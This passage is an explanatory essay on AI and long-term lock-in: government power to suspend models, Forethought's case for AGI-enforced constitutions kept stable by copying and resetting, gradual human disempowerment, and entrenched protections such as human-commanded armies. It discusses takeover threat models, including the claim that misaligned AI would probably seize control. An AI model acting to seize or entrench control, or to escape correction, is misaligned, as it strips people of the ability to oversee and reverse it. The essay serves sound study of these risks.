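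A regulator rarely knows these numbers during an emergency. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order against Fable 5 gave no details of the government's concern. The company argued that recalling a commercial model over a narrow weakness would halt new releases across the industry if applied as a general standard. The AI Act's optional talks would let a company present such evidence, but they would also keep a dangerous model in use for longer, and Article 93 sets no deadline for them.

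Rules that make AI easy to change also let a government remove good safeguards. M-25-22 replaced a memorandum on responsible AI purchasing that the previous administration had issued months earlier. The EU's amendments weakened protections by postponing the high-risk rules, but also added one by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

Lawmakers could make it easier to suspend an AI system than to weaken its safeguards. For example, one official might have the power to suspend a system for 30 days, while removing a safeguard would require published reasons and a vote. But people may disagree about which changes weaken a safeguard. For instance, requiring a benefits office to have stronger evidence before it delays a payment would protect honest claimants better but protect public money less.

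A government can also misuse the power to withdraw a model, as Judge Lin found in the California case over the wider federal ban on Claude. Expiry dates on emergency orders and quick court review would limit the damage, but a government with enough votes could change those rules too.

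## Whether AI could make arrangements permanent

Most lock-in eventually ends. Britain replaced its small coal wagons once the government owned both the railways and the mines, and leaded petrol for cars disappeared after about a century. When equipment wears out, its owner can choose again. Substitutes improve until they are worth the cost of switching, rivals take over, and the people who insisted on the old arrangement retire or die. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove several of these limits on lock-in, particularly for governments and the values they enforce.

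An arrangement must have an extremely low chance of ending each year to last for a very long time. One with a 1% yearly chance of ending has a 37% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. Its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million for it to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

The most detailed argument that AI could provide such security is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman completed in October 2022. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible, but they do not argue that anyone is likely to build them. Most of the limits in the table come from their account of why past states were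 unstable.

| What ends arrangements | Example | How AI might remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment wears out | Railway wagons | Software can move to new machines |
| Leaders die | Successions in the Soviet Union and communist China | AI does not age, and might help people live much longer |
| Supporters rebel or refuse orders | Military coups | AI could replace soldiers and officials |
| Foreign powers intervene | Nazi Germany fell after 12 years | One power could dominate all the others |
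| New technology favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Invention could slow down, or a ruler could restrict it |

Stopping rulers from ageing may not, by itself, make a regime last much longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. A ruler who did not age would still need protection from rivals and rebels.

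### An AI that enforces a constitution

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of society as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run course falls sharply. Suppose five political systems each have a 20% chance of governing the distant future, and a war raises one system's chance to 95%. The war would be a lock-in event even if the winners could easily change their system but never wanted to. A definition based on how hard a system is to leave would exclude this case.

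They acknowledge that their definition has the drawback of treating a ruler's rash decree the same way as the considered view of a society that remains open to argument. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can watch thousands of similar civilisations and count how many turn out each way.

The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the proposed method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would first train an AGI to understand a constitution and to make enforcing it its goal. It would then put the AGI in charge of the country, or build military and police AI systems that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically restart the original to check that working copies, which learn and change, still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James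 Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

Copying is the easiest part of making an arrangement permanent. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of a file, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and restores them all every year to the majority version. Even if every damaged copy contained the same error, that error would reach a majority only about once in 80 million years. But this method would also preserve any fault that all nine copies had from the start.

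It is harder to keep an AI's goal fixed as it learns about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting difficult decisions to a vote among copies that have heard the arguments in different orders. If the copies still disagreed, a very cautious institution could avoid the question, or even stop all philosophical and technological progress.

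The whole plan depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Reason to think it could hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People can give an AGI the goal they intend | A dominant power could use slow and expensive methods, and would not need superhuman AI | Nobody yet has a reliable method |
| The goal stays the same | Copies can test and reset one another | The copies may share a flaw that none of them detects |
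| One institution has overwhelming power | Most of the world's major powers might agree to create it | Rivals may refuse |
| It can stop every serious threat | It could have far more AI systems than there are people | One cyberattack might affect all of them |
| Its founders want a fixed outcome | Some past rulers wanted lasting control | They may prefer to be able to change their minds |

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that a society could store information and prevent disruption, but less confident that it could give an AGI the right goal and ensure that the AGI keeps it. Leaving aside contact with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

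In 2022, surveillance would have cost far too much for the plan that Finnveden and colleagues describe to be practical. Eight advanced chips, together probably at least as powerful as a human brain, then cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, having an AI watch one person all year would cost $87,600, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, or some seven times the world's annual output. The price would have to fall about 700-fold for the total to reach 1% of output. At the past rates that Finnveden and colleagues cite, between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, this would take roughly 11 to 37 years. They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely, since it could concentrate on threats such as weapons of mass destruction.

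### How short control could become long control

MacAskill considers an AI-enforced constitution one of several ways events this century could shape the very distant future. People who lived indefinitely could hold power indefinitely. People who design AI systems, or who one day choose their children's preferences, could pass on their own values exactly. Some people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

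Other developments could reduce disruption. New inventions would stop upsetting societies once people had discovered nearly everything they could. A single dominant power would have no foreign rivals, and several powers could coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence might have this advantage between star systems. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

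MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance would be 2,500. It would fall by a third if events made one outcome 79% likely, which would still leave a 21% chance of the other. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement, and his argument assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would greatly accelerate technological development.

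A government could pass the point of no return long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. In MacAskill's example of what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government that can secure its power for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40.

Whether the process succeeds depends on how the risks change. The table gives three versions of the example, each with a 10% chance of losing power in the first period.

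| Length of each period | Chance of losing power in each period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 years | Always 10% | About a 0.5% chance of lasting 1,000 years |
| Doubles, starting at 10 years | Always 10% | About a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years |
| Doubles, starting at 10 years | Halves each time | About an 81% chance of lasting forever |

The argument therefore holds only if each period of control makes the next one longer or safer. Long rule can have the opposite effect if a government makes more enemies or stops hearing about its mistakes.

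### Losing influence without a ruler

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. People also have direct influence through voting and consumer choice, but the influence that comes from being needed may matter more. It is easy to overlook because no society has been without it.

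The process they describe begins with competition. Once AI can do a job better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers lose business to competitors that use AI. Fewer people then train for work they expect AI to take over, which makes replacing workers even more attractive. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their income, and with it their influence over what companies produce.

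Governments would then rely less on taxing people's earnings and more on taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. If a government got 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxing people's earnings, a strike that halved those earnings would cost it 40 units. If it got only 10 units from that tax, the same strike would cost it 5.

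Soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow a government, but AI systems that replaced them might do neither. Companies could use their profits to lobby for more automation and to make it more popular. A government could tax those profits and pay everyone an income, but it would then no longer need the people who relied on it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may live comfortably but have little say in how the economy or government works. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

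This account needs fewer assumptions than an AI-enforced constitution, because it doesn't depend on a dominant power or an AI whose goal never changes. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička argues that AI is unlikely to disempower people smoothly, because they would fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. Fear of a coming breakthrough could cause an upheaval before the breakthrough happens, and he calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

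This criticism gives good reason to think that several futures are possible, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance but expected AI to help governments predict and suppress it.

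Much therefore depends on when people resist. A strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. In the first stage, employers would still need many workers, who could bargain for lasting protections.

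*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may notice a gradual loss of control only after they have given up authority, and says that this kind of loss still needs a clear formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

Differences between countries would also help, as long as they lasted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that fail for different reasons. This protection is much weaker if a single cause can affect every country, as with backup AI systems that share a cloud. Competition could be such a cause, if Dafoe is right that it eventually forces rivals to adopt the same technologies.

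### From costly to permanent

An arrangement can be very expensive to replace without being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers meets neither condition, because Parliament can still order it to hire and train new ones. The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude, but it had the authority to stop throughout.

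Dependence on a technology is more dangerous when it extends to the institutions people would use to replace it. If AI systems ran the courts, police and elections, people might need those systems' cooperation to replace them. Even then, a technical failure, a foreign government or a quarrel among the systems' owners could give people an opportunity to do so. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why human influence might shrink for generations, but they would need a further argument to show that no such opportunity would ever arise. Extinction, which they consider a plausible result, would be permanent because nobody would be left to reverse it.

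The most obvious evidence against permanence is that past empires have fallen. MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. But friction slows the ball, and nothing comparable is clearly slowing society. AI may well speed up social change before society settles, if it ever does. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% over a thousand years. This argument assumes that truly stable states exist, which is the point in dispute.

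Competition could also end an arrangement, particularly if its rulers had banned new ideas or technologies and their rivals had not. A world government would have no such rivals. Countries could instead sign a treaty and have AI systems enforce it, but each would have to verify what the others' systems were designed to do. Competition might also favour particular values less than it has in the past if AI systems became equally effective whatever their goals.

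Better planning should prevent some of the errors that brought down earlier governments. But a centralised system can repeat one error everywhere, and on military control, Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure whether a cyberattack could do worldwide damage.

The technical details also remain uncertain. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, called lock-in a weak point in his own case and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but not a tested way to give an AGI a lasting goal. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if people deploy AGI without solving this problem, misaligned AI will probably take control, and ordinary politics will not continue. That would be a disaster, but not necessarily a stable one, since the AI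 systems might change or fight one another.

### Protections that are hard to reverse

Some stability may be desirable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to preserve basic rights for a very long time, or permanently prevent the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation. They also describe institutions that would resist every change except those made through an approved process, such as democratic voting. But the AI systems that protected such an institution could protect a dictatorship just as well if someone gave them different instructions.

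Entrenching people's ability to correct mistakes is safer than entrenching a detailed set of values. Regular elections, independent courts and a ban on using AI to cancel elections would let later generations disagree with the founders about almost everything else. These protections should stay in force unless people vote to change them. An expiry date is useful for permission to run an AI system, but if the ban had one, a ruler who wanted to cancel elections could block its renewal.

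Lawmakers could also require two successive parliaments to approve any change to these protections. If a majority hostile to elections had a 10% chance of winning each parliament, and the results were independent, it would have a 1% chance of winning two in a row. The same rule would delay useful corrections. A correction with a 60% chance of approval in each parliament would have a 36% chance of passing both, though its supporters could try again.

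When people are unsure what to protect, they can begin with a temporary agreement. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a hypothetical month-long convention of all countries that adopts a constitution for one year and then renegotiates it. Similarly, a one-month pause in AI development could lead to a longer one if decision-makers found they needed more time. As in lock-in escape velocity, each temporary arrangement can lead to a longer one, but here people reconsider the decision at each step. A government could abuse this process by repeatedly extending emergency powers, so each extension should require the consent of people outside the government.

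A country could also require that humans, rather than AI systems, command its soldiers and count its votes. A government that wanted to stay in power illegally would then need the help of many people, any of whom could refuse. This would preserve some of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues consider valuable. It would also cost more, and could leave the country weaker than a rival with a fully automated army. The rule would be easier to keep if rival countries adopted it too and could check one another's compliance.
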